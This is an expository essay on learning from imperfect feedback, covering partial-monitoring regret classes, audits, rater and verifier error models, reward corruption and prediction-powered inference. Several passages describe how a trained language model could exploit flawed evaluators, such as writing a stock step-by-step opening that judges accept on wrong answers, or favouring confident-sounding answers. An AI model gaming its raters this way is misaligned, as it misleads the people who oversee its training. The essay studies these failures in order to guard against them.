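Some standard learners don't benefit from this option because they never use it. *Thompson sampling* picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. An audited answer is never the best action, so Thompson sampling never audits and its regret stays linear. *Optimistic* methods choose the action with the highest plausible reward. They never audit either, because the same answer without an audit always has a plausible reward higher by c. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) note in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* that neither principle is enough for every partial-monitoring game. They instead use *information-directed sampling*, which chooses a mix of actions that minimises the squared expected regret divided by the information gained. An audit adds regret but also provides information,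 so a learner following this rule will sometimes choose it.

With free audits, the rate improves to √T. At c = 0, style A with an audit has the same losses as style A without one, so it is equally good on the border and its signals count as local. Some regret remains because the learner still has to work out which style is correct more often, and early on it will sometimes choose wrong.

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes games as easy when information has a small price and hard when it has a heavy price. This intuition is helpful as long as "small" means a price that shrinks along with the gap. A fixed audit price of 0.001 still makes the game hard, though in practice that may not matter for a long time. At that price, the total for auditing all of the first 10,000 rounds is only 10, compared with a √T of 100, and it does not overtake √T until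 a million rounds.

*Dynamic pricing* is also a hard game, though nothing in it resembles an audit. A seller sets a price and learns only whether the customer bought, not how much the customer would have paid. Bartók and colleagues show that the seller can compare two adjacent prices by trying just those two, but comparing a price of 1 with a price of 3 also requires trying a price of 2, even when 2 is worse than both.

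The T^(2/3) rate is a worst case over all values of p, and the difficult values are near 1/2. If p is well away from 1/2, a few audits are enough to show which side of 1/2 it is on. Bartók and colleagues prove that their algorithm has regret of order √T in hard games, up to a logarithmic factor, when the outcome distribution is at least a fixed distance from the borders that lack local observability. The algorithm needs no advance information about whether this condition holds. In simulations with five prices, it did much better than Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's algorithm on such distributions and slightly worse on distributions close to the borders.

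### Asking an expert instead of answering

In a different arrangement, the learner can request an audit instead of answering. It passes the question to an expert, incurs a loss of c whichever style would have been correct, and then sees the truth. Lattimore and Szepesvári present this as a spam filter with the three options "spam", "not spam" and "don't know".

| | Loss if A is correct | Loss if B is correct | Signal |
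|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0 | 1 | blank |
| Style B | 1 | 0 | blank |
| Ask the expert | c | c | which style was correct |

At p = 1/2, either style is wrong half the time, so guessing has an expected loss of 1/2. The class depends on whether the loss from asking is more or less than this.

Suppose c = 0.3. Style A is best when p is at least 0.7, style B is best when p is at most 0.3, and asking is best in between. A and B are no longer neighbours, because the cell for asking separates them. Each is a neighbour of asking, and the expert's answer alone reveals both loss differences. For A against asking, the weights are −0.3 and +0.7. The game is therefore locally observable, and the rate is √T.

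Now suppose c = 0.6. Asking is never best, so A and B are neighbours again. Neither gives any signal, so the game is hard and regret grows as T^(2/3).

At exactly c = 1/2, asking is best only at p = 1/2, where it ties with both styles. Antos and colleagues excluded such cases from their classification because they did not know the minimax regret, but the 2018 theorem includes them. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) counts an action as local if its losses are a weighted average of the two neighbours' losses. Asking has losses (½, ½), the equal mix of (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the expert's signal counts and the regret rate is √T.

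| Arrangement | Price | Class | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | Hopeless | T |
| Audit added to the answer | c > 0 | Hard | T^(2/3) |
| Audit added to the answer | c = 0 | Easy | √T |
| Expert replaces the answer | c > 1/2 | Hard | T^(2/3) |
| Expert replaces the answer | 0 < c ≤ 1/2 | Easy | √T |
| Expert replaces the answer | c = 0 | Trivial | 0 |

The rate jumps at c = 1/2, but the regret over a fixed number of rounds does not. Raising c from 0.500 to 0.501 changes any learner's regret over 1,000 rounds by at most 1, and the difference becomes large only over long runs.

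A learner with a good regret rate can still have a large loss. With c = 0.3 and p = 0.6, the best action is to ask every time, which gives a total loss of 300 over 1,000 rounds. A learner with low regret does almost as well, but it still asks the expert on most questions.

*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. A service has a cheap weak model and an expensive strong one. If it serves the weak model's answer, it never finds out whether that answer was right. It can instead query the strong model and serve that answer, for a loss of 1. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 5, querying is better once the weak model is wrong more than 20% of the time. The game is easy because querying is sometimes the best action and also reveals whether the weak model was right. It has the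 same structure as the older problem of *apple tasting*, in which an orchard can test whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, and can't sell it afterwards.

Their analysis assumes the strong model is correct. A service that learns this way detects disagreements between the weak model and the strong one. If the strong model is wrong on some questions, its answers are another form of feedback rather than an audit.

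### Constants that the rates hide

The theorem describes how regret grows with T but gives no constant in front of the rate. Lattimore and Szepesvári call this constant poorly understood, and their 2019 paper contains some of the few explicit bounds. For an easy game with K actions and d outcomes, and no duplicate or borderline actions, the regret is at most

K^(3/2) · (d + 1) · √(8T ln K).

For the expert game with c = 0.3, this is about 46√T. Regret cannot exceed T in this game, so the bound is uninformative for roughly the first 2,100 rounds. With c = 0.6, their bound for hard games is about 5.1 · T^(2/3), which is lower than 46√T until about 550,000 rounds. These are upper bounds, and the true regret may be much smaller, but knowing a game's class is not enough to predict the regret over a realistic number of rounds.

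The bound for hard games also depends on the size of the weights w. Lattimore and Szepesvári's limit on these weights grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, which they believe is unavoidable in general. In the game with 16 outcomes, two styles and optional audits of either style's answer, the limit is about 1.6 million, but weights of 1 are enough because an audit directly reveals whether the audited answer was wrong.

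The classification also treats all hopeless games alike. Choosing a style by coin toss, for example, has half the worst-case regret of always using style A, but both count as linear. Rustichini, whose 1999 paper started the field, used a more lenient definition of regret that compares the learner with a goal it can achieve from its signals.

### Beyond finite tables

Finite tables quickly become unwieldy. In an ordinary bandit with K actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1, an outcome has to specify the reward of every action, so the table needs 2^K columns, or more than a billion for 30 actions. Kirschner and colleagues avoid this with *linear* partial monitoring, where the environment is an unknown vector θ. Each action's reward is a known weighted sum of the entries of θ, and its signal consists of other known weighted sums plus noise. Describing the same bandit this way takes only K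 numbers.

*Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) proved that the four classes carry over to this setting when the number of actions is finite. Global observability here means that the learner can write the difference between two actions' reward weights as a combination of the signal weights.

Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, extended this to losses that an adversary chooses. Their algorithm is practical for many kinds of losses, and its bounds show more clearly how the regret depends on the signals. In one of their examples, each signal is mostly the average loss of all actions, plus a small fraction ε of the chosen action's loss. Subtracting two such signals cancels the average, and dividing by ε recovers the loss difference. The game is therefore easy for any positive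 ε. But at ε = 0.01 the division multiplies any random error by 100, so a learner with noisy signals would need 10,000 times as many of them for the same accuracy. A rater who responds mainly to what all answers share would cause this problem.

Games fall into only four rates under such restrictions. Di Gennaro and colleagues cite a result by Lattimore that if there can be infinitely many outcomes, every exponent of T from 1/2 to 1 occurs in some game, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of T.

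Most real learners also see something before they act, such as the text of the question. In the *contextual* version, the outcome distribution depends on this information, and the learner is compared with the best choice for each context. Balagopalan and colleagues explain that the rates for easy and hard games stay the same. But the algorithm that was known to achieve them had to solve an optimisation problem with no known efficient method in every round.

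Their 2026 paper replaces it with two simpler rules. In hard games, the learner usually takes the action that looks best and explores at random in a small share of rounds. In easy games, it tries each action with a probability that falls as the action's estimated gap grows. Both rules work with general prediction models, and Balagopalan and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on a simulated labelling task and on language-model routing. The guarantees assume that the prediction model can represent the true outcome distribution and that the loss and feedback matrices are known.

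The learner can know the feedback matrix without knowing how raters behave, because unknown rater behaviour can be part of the outcome, as in the 16-outcome game. That game is hopeless because the learner has to allow for every distribution over the 16 outcomes. Restricting the possibilities can change a game's class. Kirschner and colleagues describe a game with a constant signal that is trivial if the unknown parameters must be probabilities and hopeless if they can also be negative. Similarly, if a designer could rule out every p below 1/2 in the game with blank signals, style A would always be a best choice and the learner would need no signal.

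## Assumptions that identify the truth without audits

If a designer can rule out some environments, the best action may be identifiable without any audits. In the two-style example, ruling out world 2 is enough. Researchers have studied several assumptions that rule out environments in this way, and these differ mainly in the kinds of rater error they allow.

### The same error rates for every answer

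Suppose raters approve a fraction ρ0 of wrong answers and reject a fraction ρ1 of correct ones, whatever the style. ρ0 is the *false-positive rate* and ρ1 is the *false-negative rate*. If a style is correct with probability μ, its approval rate is

ρ0 · (1 − μ) + (1 − ρ1) · μ = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) · μ.

This is a straight line in μ. If ρ0 + ρ1 is below 1, the line slopes upwards, so the style with more approvals also has more correct answers. Choosing the better style therefore doesn't require the value of ρ0 or ρ1.

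Each world fixes two points on the line, one per style, so we can solve for the error rates:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| False-positive rate ρ0 | 0.475 | 0.825 |
| False-negative rate ρ1 | 0.275 | 0.425 |
| ρ0 + ρ1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

In world 2, raters would have to approve 82.5% of wrong answers but only 57.5% of correct ones. A designer who is sure that raters approve correct answers more often than wrong ones can therefore exclude world 2.

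The shallow slope still slows learning, because a 40-point gap in correctness produces only a 10-point gap in approval, which takes about 16 times as many observations to detect. True regret is four times the approval regret. If approval regret is 447 after 100,000 rounds, true regret is about 1,790, or 1.8% per round, and this percentage keeps falling as rounds accumulate.

The weak point is that the error rates must be equal across styles. Suppose raters approve 50% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones in style A, but approve 15% of wrong answers and reject 35% of correct ones in style B. Within each style, they are much more likely to approve a correct answer than a wrong one. But if A is correct 50% of the time and B 90%, the approval rates are again 70% for A and 60% for B. This is world 2 with raters who are fairly competent but too lenient toward A.

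### Correcting a verifier's marks

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to train language models on mathematics problems. The feedback comes from a verifier, an automatic checker that passes or fails each answer. In one analysis the paper cites, over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker failed were correct. Often the checker had not recognised an equivalent form of the right answer.

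Their *backward correction* solves the formula for correctness. It replaces each mark (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) with

(mark − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, the corrected mark is about 1.29 for a pass and about −0.14 for a fail. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its corrected mark averages 1, while a wrong answer's averages 0. The correction requires knowing both rates, and it amplifies noise when their sum is close to 1. With the rates from world 1, the two marks would be 2.1 and −1.9.

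The *forward correction* requires only the false-negative rate, ρ1. It gives a pass a weight of ρ1 and a fail a weight of ρ1 − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of correct ones.

When error rates are equal, the average update on uncorrected marks points in the right direction and is only shorter, by a factor of 0.7 in this example, although Cai and colleagues describe training on such marks as biased. They acknowledge part of this in an appendix, where they note that adding a constant to every mark leaves the average update unchanged. Any benefit from correcting the marks must come from practical details, such as finite batches or the strength of the marks relative to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

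Cai and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and usually standardises their marks by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both corrections only shift and rescale the marks, so standardising would cancel them entirely. Cai and colleagues therefore leave standardisation out of the corrected runs, and some of those runs' advantage over ordinary GRPO could come from that change rather than from correcting for the error rates.

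To estimate ρ1 during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of failed answers to a second verifier, a small language model. Suppose a checker passes 600 answers and fails 400, and the second verifier overturns 5 of 40 sampled fails. The estimated number of false negatives among the 400 is then 50, which gives a ρ1 of 50/650, or about 8%. This calculation treats every pass as correct and every overturned fail as a real mistake by the checker.

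The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Checker's marks | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction improves on the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When the second verifier was simply used to overturn fail verdicts, three of the four models got worse, which is a reason to doubt that its verdicts are close to the truth. All four models are small by current standards.

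Cai and colleagues also tested unequal error rates, with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. The smallest Qwen model scored 20.3% without training and 17.6% after training on uncorrected marks, but 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. This is encouraging, but in this test a model can switch to a format that the checker marks more accurately without getting more answers wrong. In world 2, the style that raters favour has more errors. For such cases, Cai and colleagues show that the correction leaves a bias equal to the covariance, among equally correct answers, between the verifier's errors and the features that training can strengthen. They cite work in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step, which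 a model can easily learn to write.

### Several raters with independent errors

With several raters, a learner can estimate error rates from how often they agree. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, for clinicians who assess the same patients. It treats both the raters' error rates and the correctness of each answer as unknown. Starting from a guess, such as the majority vote, it alternates between two steps:

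1. Estimate each rater's error rates as if the current guesses about the answers were right.
2. Recompute the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.

It stops when the numbers settle.

A simplified case shows where the information comes from. Suppose each rater is right with a fixed probability p, whether or not the answer is correct, and the raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. Writing d = 2p − 1 for each rater, the algebra gives

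2 · (agreement rate) − 1 = d₁ · d₂.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The products d₁d₂, d₁d₃ and d₂d₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so d₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If we take the positive root, d₁ = 0.8, rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3, so we can find all three accuracies without checking any answers against the truth.

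But d₁ could also be −0.8, in which case the raters would be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, with exactly the same agreement rates. The ratings have the same distribution if we exchange "correct" and "wrong" for every answer and replace each rater's accuracy p with 1 − p. This exchange is called the *label swap*. A style that was correct 90% of the time is now correct 10% of the time, so the swap reverses the order of the styles. More ratings don't help, so the usual solution is to assume that most raters do better than chance.

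The full method, with separate false-positive and false-negative rates, needs at least three raters. Three raters produce eight patterns of votes and so seven independent frequencies, which matches the seven unknowns (two error rates per rater and the share of correct answers). Two raters produce only three independent frequencies, which are too few to determine the five unknowns.

Independence is the harder requirement. It means that once we know whether an answer is correct, one rater's vote gives no further information about another's. Suppose three raters ignore correctness and approve answers that sound confident, and each recognises a confident tone 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of answers, so the method estimates that each is right 90% of the time, but that figure is their accuracy at recognising tone, not correctness. Suppose a fourth rater checks every fact. If half of the answers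 sound confident and tone is unrelated to correctness, this rater agrees with each of the others half the time. The method then estimates the fact-checker's accuracy at 50%, the same as chance, and gives those votes no weight.

Human and model judges both prefer assertive answers, so this failure is realistic. Consensus also fails in the simulation by Ghasemi and Crowley in which every evaluator is biased.

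### A limit on the total error

Another approach allows raters to share errors, and to err in different ways at different times, but limits how much they err in all. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work this out for comparisons. In each of T rounds, the learner produces one output, a fixed reference policy produces another, and M sources each vote for one of the two. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's output with some probability p\*, which depends on the difference in true reward. Source m prefers it with probability pₘ. The assumption is that

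Σ |pₘ − p\*| ≤ ω

for every source, where the sum runs over all T rounds, whichever outputs the learner chooses. A source that is off by 20 percentage points in 1% of 1,000 rounds has a total error of 2. If it is off by 20 points in every round, its total error is 200.

The same idea works for approval rates. If raters approve 70% of A's answers and 60% of B's although B is better, their errors on the two styles must add up to more than 10 points, so the error on at least one style exceeds 5 points. Using that style for 1,000 rounds would produce a total error above 50. Assuming ω is at most 50 therefore excludes every world in which B is better. It also excludes world 1, where raters favor the right style but undervalue it by 20 points.

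Regret here is the shortfall in p\*, or how much less often an ideal judge would prefer the learner's outputs than the best policy's. When the learner knows how actions change the state, the algorithm of Shi and colleagues has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the complexity of the reward. They also prove that no learner can guarantee regret of smaller order than max(√(T/M), ω).

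The √(T/M) term comes from random variation in the votes and shrinks as the number of sources grows. The ω term doesn't shrink, and its lower bound comes from the two-world argument with a small gap. An ideal judge prefers one action to the reference with probability ½ + ω/T and the other with probability ½. Every source votes by tossing a fair coin, so its total error is at most ω and the votes contain no information about which action is better. The regrets in the two possible worlds add up to ω, so one of them is at least ω/2.

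If T = 10,000 and ω = 50, increasing the number of sources from 4 to 100 lowers the upper bound from 100 to 60, ignoring constants, but adding more sources can never bring it below 50. When the learner must also learn how actions change the state, the bound gains a term of order √T that does not shrink as sources are added, because all the sources vote on the same outputs.

A learner that treats the votes as unbiased can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard optimistic method has regret of order ω√T, capped at order T. For T = 10,000 and ω = 10, that is 1,000, compared with 110 for their bound with a single source. The standard method fits the bias along with everything else, and its confidence range accounts only for random variation. The range can therefore exclude the truth, and the method keeps choosing actions that look good because of the bias. Their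 algorithm gives less weight to comparisons its model was very uncertain about, because a small bias in those comparisons can shift the fit a lot.

I doubt that real raters satisfy this assumption with a useful ω. For average regret to vanish, the average error per round has to vanish too. Shi and colleagues motivate their model with lasting differences between sources, such as different tastes in style and verbosity. But a source that is off by one point in every round has an ω of 0.01 · T, which makes the regret bound linear in T again. The designer must also choose a value for ω in advance, and if it is too low, the only remaining guarantee is that regret does not exceed T.

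### Reports from other states

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward signal there is faulty, as in the shower that short-circuits the robot's sensor, the learner has no other source of information about that state's reward. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, in which the learner can receive reports about the rewards of states other than the one it is in.

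They assume that at most q states are corrupt, meaning that reports received there may be false. Some states may also be known to be safe, perhaps because the designers have tested the sensors there. The learner can find every true reward if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- it can receive a report about that state in a safe state, or
- it can receive reports about that state in more than 2q states.

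Under the second condition, at most q reports are false, so the majority is right. Everitt and colleagues prove that the average regret per round then goes to zero for a learner that maximises expected true reward. Learning the rewards can still take a long time. Their bound on the learning time under random exploration grows exponentially with the travel time between states. It is 768,000 rounds for 10 states, 2 actions and a travel time of 3 rounds.

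Suppose there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If the learner is told in both states that the first reward is 0 and the second is 1, this must be true, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the learner would be told only "0" in the first state and "1" in the second. One of these signals could be false, so the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1).

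These conditions fit errors that depend on the learner's state when it receives the report, such as a broken sensor. They fit less well when the error comes from the thing being judged. If a confident answer misleads everyone who reads it, the reports about it are false in every state, and a majority vote confirms the error. Without a limit on corruption, the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to decoupled feedback too. One of their examples of decoupled feedback, an occasional careful evaluation by a person, is effectively an audit if the learner receives it in a safe state.

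### Feedback that depends only on the hidden reward

In *interaction-grounded learning*, the learner receives a signal, such as a gesture, a typed reply or a follow-up question, and has to work out which signals mean success. In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the hidden reward is 0 or 1, and the signal may depend on the context, such as who the user is. But once the context and the reward are fixed, the signal cannot depend on the action. There must also be a rule, unknown to the learner, that recovers the reward exactly from the context and the signal.

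This is stricter than assuming equal error rates. Suppose there is only one context, and the only signals are approval and rejection. Either approval always means "correct" or it always means "wrong", so if the two styles have approval rates of 70% and 60%, they are correct either 70% and 60% of the time or 30% and 40% of the time. This excludes both world 1 and world 2. The two remaining possibilities differ by a label swap, and choosing between them takes another assumption.

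Zhang and colleagues assume that success is rare. With K actions, the success probabilities must sum to at most some α below K/2, and the best action must succeed with probability above α/(K − α). A multiple-choice question with ten options and one right answer qualifies. If the learner picks options at random, a success signal always follows the same option, while a failure signal could follow any of the other nine. The learner therefore trains a model to predict, from the signal, which option it chose. It treats a signal as a success if the model predicts an option from it with high probability.

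The same procedure fails if success is common. With nine right answers and one wrong one, the failure signal identifies a single option, so the learner mistakes it for success and picks the wrong answer every time.

The 2024 algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3), the same exponent as in hard partial-monitoring games, because it chooses at random in about T^(2/3) rounds. With a sharp threshold, a small error in an estimated probability near the threshold could turn a failure into a success or the reverse, so the algorithm uses a gradual ramp instead. The ramp underestimates the reward of some actions, but it is exact for the best action if the probabilities are accurate.

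*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to sequences of actions with one signal at the end, as in a conversation that the user judges by its final answer. The algorithm first learns how to reach each possible final state and ignores those it can rarely reach. In the remaining states, it picks its last action at random, trains the same kind of prediction model, and then learns a policy from the decoded rewards. Its regret is of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 after 10,000 conversations, compared with 464 for T^(2/3). The lowest achievable rate is unknown.

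For sequences, the designer also has to supply the value of some final states. In these states every action has the same expected reward c, for example when a chatbot is stuck giving generic replies. The signals there do not identify any action, so they contain no information about c, and the learner cannot tell whether the state is worth reaching. The designer might, for example, set c = 0 for "I don't know".

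In a simulation with three steps and five actions, where the signal's meaning was reversed in 30% of conversations, the algorithm approached an average reward of 0.7 after 40,000 episodes, compared with a best possible reward of 0.729. On about 3,700 restaurant and cinema booking dialogues, it reached 0.95 out of 1. The simulation was built to satisfy the assumptions, so its result is evidence that the algorithm works when they are true. Users who thank an assistant for a confident wrong answer would violate them.

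### Can feedback confirm any of these assumptions?

Feedback can sometimes prove an assumption false:

| Assumption | Feedback that contradicts it | A violation that feedback does not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates, with stated values of ρ0 and ρ1 | An approval rate below ρ0 or above 1 − ρ1 | Raters who are too easy on one style |
| Independent raters | With four or more raters, agreement rates that no set of accuracies can produce | Raters who all respond to a confident tone |
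| Total error of at most ω | Two sources whose preference probabilities differ by more than 2ω in total | Sources that make the same error |
| At most q corrupt states | Conflicting reports about a state, with more than q states on each side | The same false report in every state |
| Signals that depend only on context and reward, with success rare | Signals that never help to predict the action | Success that is common instead of rare |

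Feedback cannot confirm an assumption that rules out one of two worlds that produce the same distribution of feedback. Suppose the assumption is true in world 1 and false in world 2. Any test based on feedback raises an alarm equally often in both, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate in world 1 detects the violation in world 2 only 5% of the time, however many ratings it uses.

Checking some answers can reveal the violation. The raters who approve 50% of A's wrong answers and 15% of B's produce the same approval rates as in world 1, but we can see that they are more lenient toward A once we know which answers are wrong.

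## What an audit must reveal to make the best action identifiable

Audits give the learner a second source of information about which style is better. They help only if auditing the learner's chosen answers would not give the same results in every world that is still possible.

### The identifiability condition

If two environments are both consistent with the feedback and the designer's assumptions but have different best actions, the learner must have a positive probability of taking an audit whose result has a different distribution in each.

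If a pair of environments fails this condition, every approval and audit result has the same distribution in both. The two-world argument then applies to the whole record, and regret grows in proportion to T however many audits the learner takes. If every pair passes and the list of environments is finite, each informative audit adds a fixed positive amount to the KL divergence, so repeating those audits rules out the wrong environments with as much certainty as the designer wants.

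Worlds 1 and 2 pass, because style A is correct 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives an upper limit on the number of audits needed. For N independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²), and the same limit applies to falling short by t. Suppose we audit N answers in style A and guess world 1 if more than 70% are correct. We guess wrong only if the average is off by at least 20 percentage points, which has a probability of at most exp(−0.08N), or less than 1% once N reaches 58. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number needed. Exact binomial probabilities show that 25 audits are enough if we guess world 1 whenever at most six of the answers are wrong.

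With more than two candidate environments, the learner can eliminate them one at a time and stop as soon as the remaining ones share a best action. Suppose there is also a world 3, where style A is correct 80% of the time. By the same inequality, 103 audits of style A are enough to tell world 2 from the other two with at most a 1% chance of error. If the audits rule out world 2, the learner can stop, because worlds 1 and 3 have the same best action. Telling those two apart could take up to 922 audits and would not change the choice.

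### Audits that miss the difference

*Coverage* means that audits reach every action, state or output on which the remaining environments differ. It is easy to lose, even with a large audit budget.

An audit can fail to identify the best action if it covers only the answers that the learner gives. Suppose style A is correct 60% of the time in two worlds, while style B is correct 40% of the time in one and 90% in the other. A learner that always uses A, because raters prefer it, can audit 10,000 answers and find only that A is correct 60% of the time. Auditing 37 B answers would identify the world with at most a 1% chance of error. If the learner explores by using B in 1% of rounds and audits 5% of its answers, it audits one B answer every 2,000 rounds on average, so auditing 37 takes about 74,000 rounds. Generating some B answers for the auditor is much faster.

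*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves a sharp version of this for systems that learn from recorded demonstrations. Its construction has two possible worlds. The demonstrator always takes action 0, which earns ½ in both, while action 1 would earn 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The record includes the true outcome of every demonstration, so it is as informative as an audit of every action taken, yet it is identical in the two worlds.

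By the two-world argument, every learner that sees only this record has a worst-case regret of at least ¼ per decision, and one that copies the demonstrator has a worst case of ½. One trial of action 1 identifies the world and allows zero regret from then on. (The trial itself loses ½ in the second world, which Yu's regret does not include.)

Having both actions in the record may still not be enough. In another of Yu's examples, the demonstrator sees a fair coin Z, hidden from the learner, and picks action A = Z. In one world the outcome equals the action, and in the other it equals the coin. Either way, the record is half action 0 with outcome 0 and half action 1 with outcome 1. Forcing action 1 would give an outcome of 1 every time in the first world but only half the time in the second.

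Action 1 is a best choice in both of those worlds, so confusing them is harmless by itself. It matters if action 1 also carries a known penalty of 0.1, because action 1 is then best in the first world (0.9 against 0) but not in the second (0.4 against 0.5). The same could happen if support staff use style A only for questions they know are easy. Audits of their past answers would overrate A, but audits of answers with randomly assigned styles would not.

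Auditing only some outputs within a style causes a different gap. Suppose the auditor checks only approved answers. The table shows how 100 answers in each style might divide up:

| | Approved, correct | Approved, wrong | Rejected, correct | Rejected, wrong | Correct in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A, either world | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 65 |
| Style B, first world | 50 | 10 | 5 | 35 | 55 |
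| Style B, second world | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 80 |

Style A is better in the first world and style B in the second, but checking every approved answer gives the same results in both, because B's two rows differ only among rejected answers. Checking only rejected or flagged answers never finds an error that was approved. The appeals that Cai and colleagues sent to a second verifier had this limitation. They could reveal good answers that the checker had failed, but not bad answers that it had passed.

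Designers can still focus on suspicious answers if they audit the rest occasionally. Suppose they audit flagged answers with probability 50% and all others with probability 2%. Weighting each audited answer by the inverse of its audit probability, 2 for flagged answers and 50 for the others, makes the weighted sample representative. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) proves that similar corrective weights remove the bias from estimates of a model's error. It also finds that using them to train a large neural network can be ineffective or even harmful, so they are safer for measurement than for training. Weighting cannot correct for a group of answers that has no chance of being audited. *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019) similarly recommends requesting more labels in regions where past data rarely contains them.

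Audits also fail if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the raters. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) measures the value of adding a language-model judge to a panel by how much the judge reduces the best achievable squared error in predicting the true label. A judge that copies the panel does not reduce this error. An audit by such a judge would pass 70% of A's answers in both world 1 and world 2, so it would fail the identifiability condition.

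Partial copying is harder to notice. Suppose an auditor repeats the raters' verdict on half of the answers and checks the other half properly. Style A then passes 80% of audits in world 1 and 60% in world 2. A designer who knows about the copying can still separate the worlds, but the Hoeffding limit rises from 58 audits to 231. A designer who takes the audits at face value still picks the right style unless the auditor copies more than 80% of verdicts. Above 80%, the audits rank A above B even in world 2, and more audits only make the designer more confident in the wrong style.

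### Correcting cheap feedback with audits

Reliable audits make even biased approvals useful again. The learner can use each answer's approval as a first estimate and use audits to measure how far off the approvals are.

For one answer, let f be the feedback and Y the truth. We audit the answer with probability p, and B is 1 if we do and 0 if we don't. The *audit-corrected estimate* is

f + (B/p) · (Y − f).

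With p = 0.05, an unaudited answer counts as f. An audited answer counts as f + 20(Y − f), because it represents 20 answers like it. If raters approve 20 wrong answers, each has f = 1 and Y = 0. On average we audit one of them, and it counts as 1 − 20 = −19. The other 19 count as 1 each, so the total is 0, the true number of correct answers.

To see that this works in general, rewrite the estimate as

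Y + (B/p − 1) · (Y − f).

The decision to audit must not depend on Y or f, so B is independent of both. Since B/p averages 1, the second term averages 0 whatever the bias in f, and the estimate is unbiased. For the same reason, the second term is uncorrelated with Y, so the variances of the two terms add up. The average of (B/p − 1)² is (1 − p)/p, which gives

variance = Var(Y) + ((1 − p)/p) · E[(Y − f)²].

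When f and Y are both 0 or 1, E[(Y − f)²] is simply the share of answers on which the raters are wrong. At p = 0.05, the multiplier (1 − p)/p is 19. Here are the results for a style that is correct half of the time, so that Var(Y) = 0.25:

| Method | Raters wrong on | Variance per answer | Standard error over 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit-corrected, good feedback | 5% | 1.20 | 1.1 points |
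| Audit-corrected, poor feedback | 40% | 7.85 | 2.8 points |
| Average of the 500 audits, no feedback | – | 5.00 | 2.2 points |

With good feedback, the 500 audits give an estimate as precise as about 2,080 audits would without it. With poor feedback, the estimate is still unbiased but noisier than one from the audits alone. The two estimates are equally precise when E[(Y − f)²] equals Var(Y), which here corresponds to an error rate of 25%.

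Approvals can be a poor choice of f even when they contain useful information. In world 1, style A is correct 90% of the time and raters approve 70% of its answers. If they approve only correct answers, they are wrong on 20% of all answers, and using their approvals as f gives a variance of 3.89, compared with 1.8 for audits alone. But earlier audits could show that two thirds of the rejected answers are correct. Setting f to 1 for approved answers and 2/3 for rejected ones reduces the variance to about 1.36.

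The method is known as *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 paper of the same name, for scientists with a few careful measurements and many machine-learning predictions. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how the predictions arise. *PERRY* (2025), which evaluates decision policies with auxiliary data, gives the simplest form of the estimator, which is the average prediction over a large dataset plus the average error over a small labelled one. *PPI++* (2023) points out that inaccurate predictions can make the intervals wider than those from labelled data alone, and offers a version that adapts to the predictions' quality.

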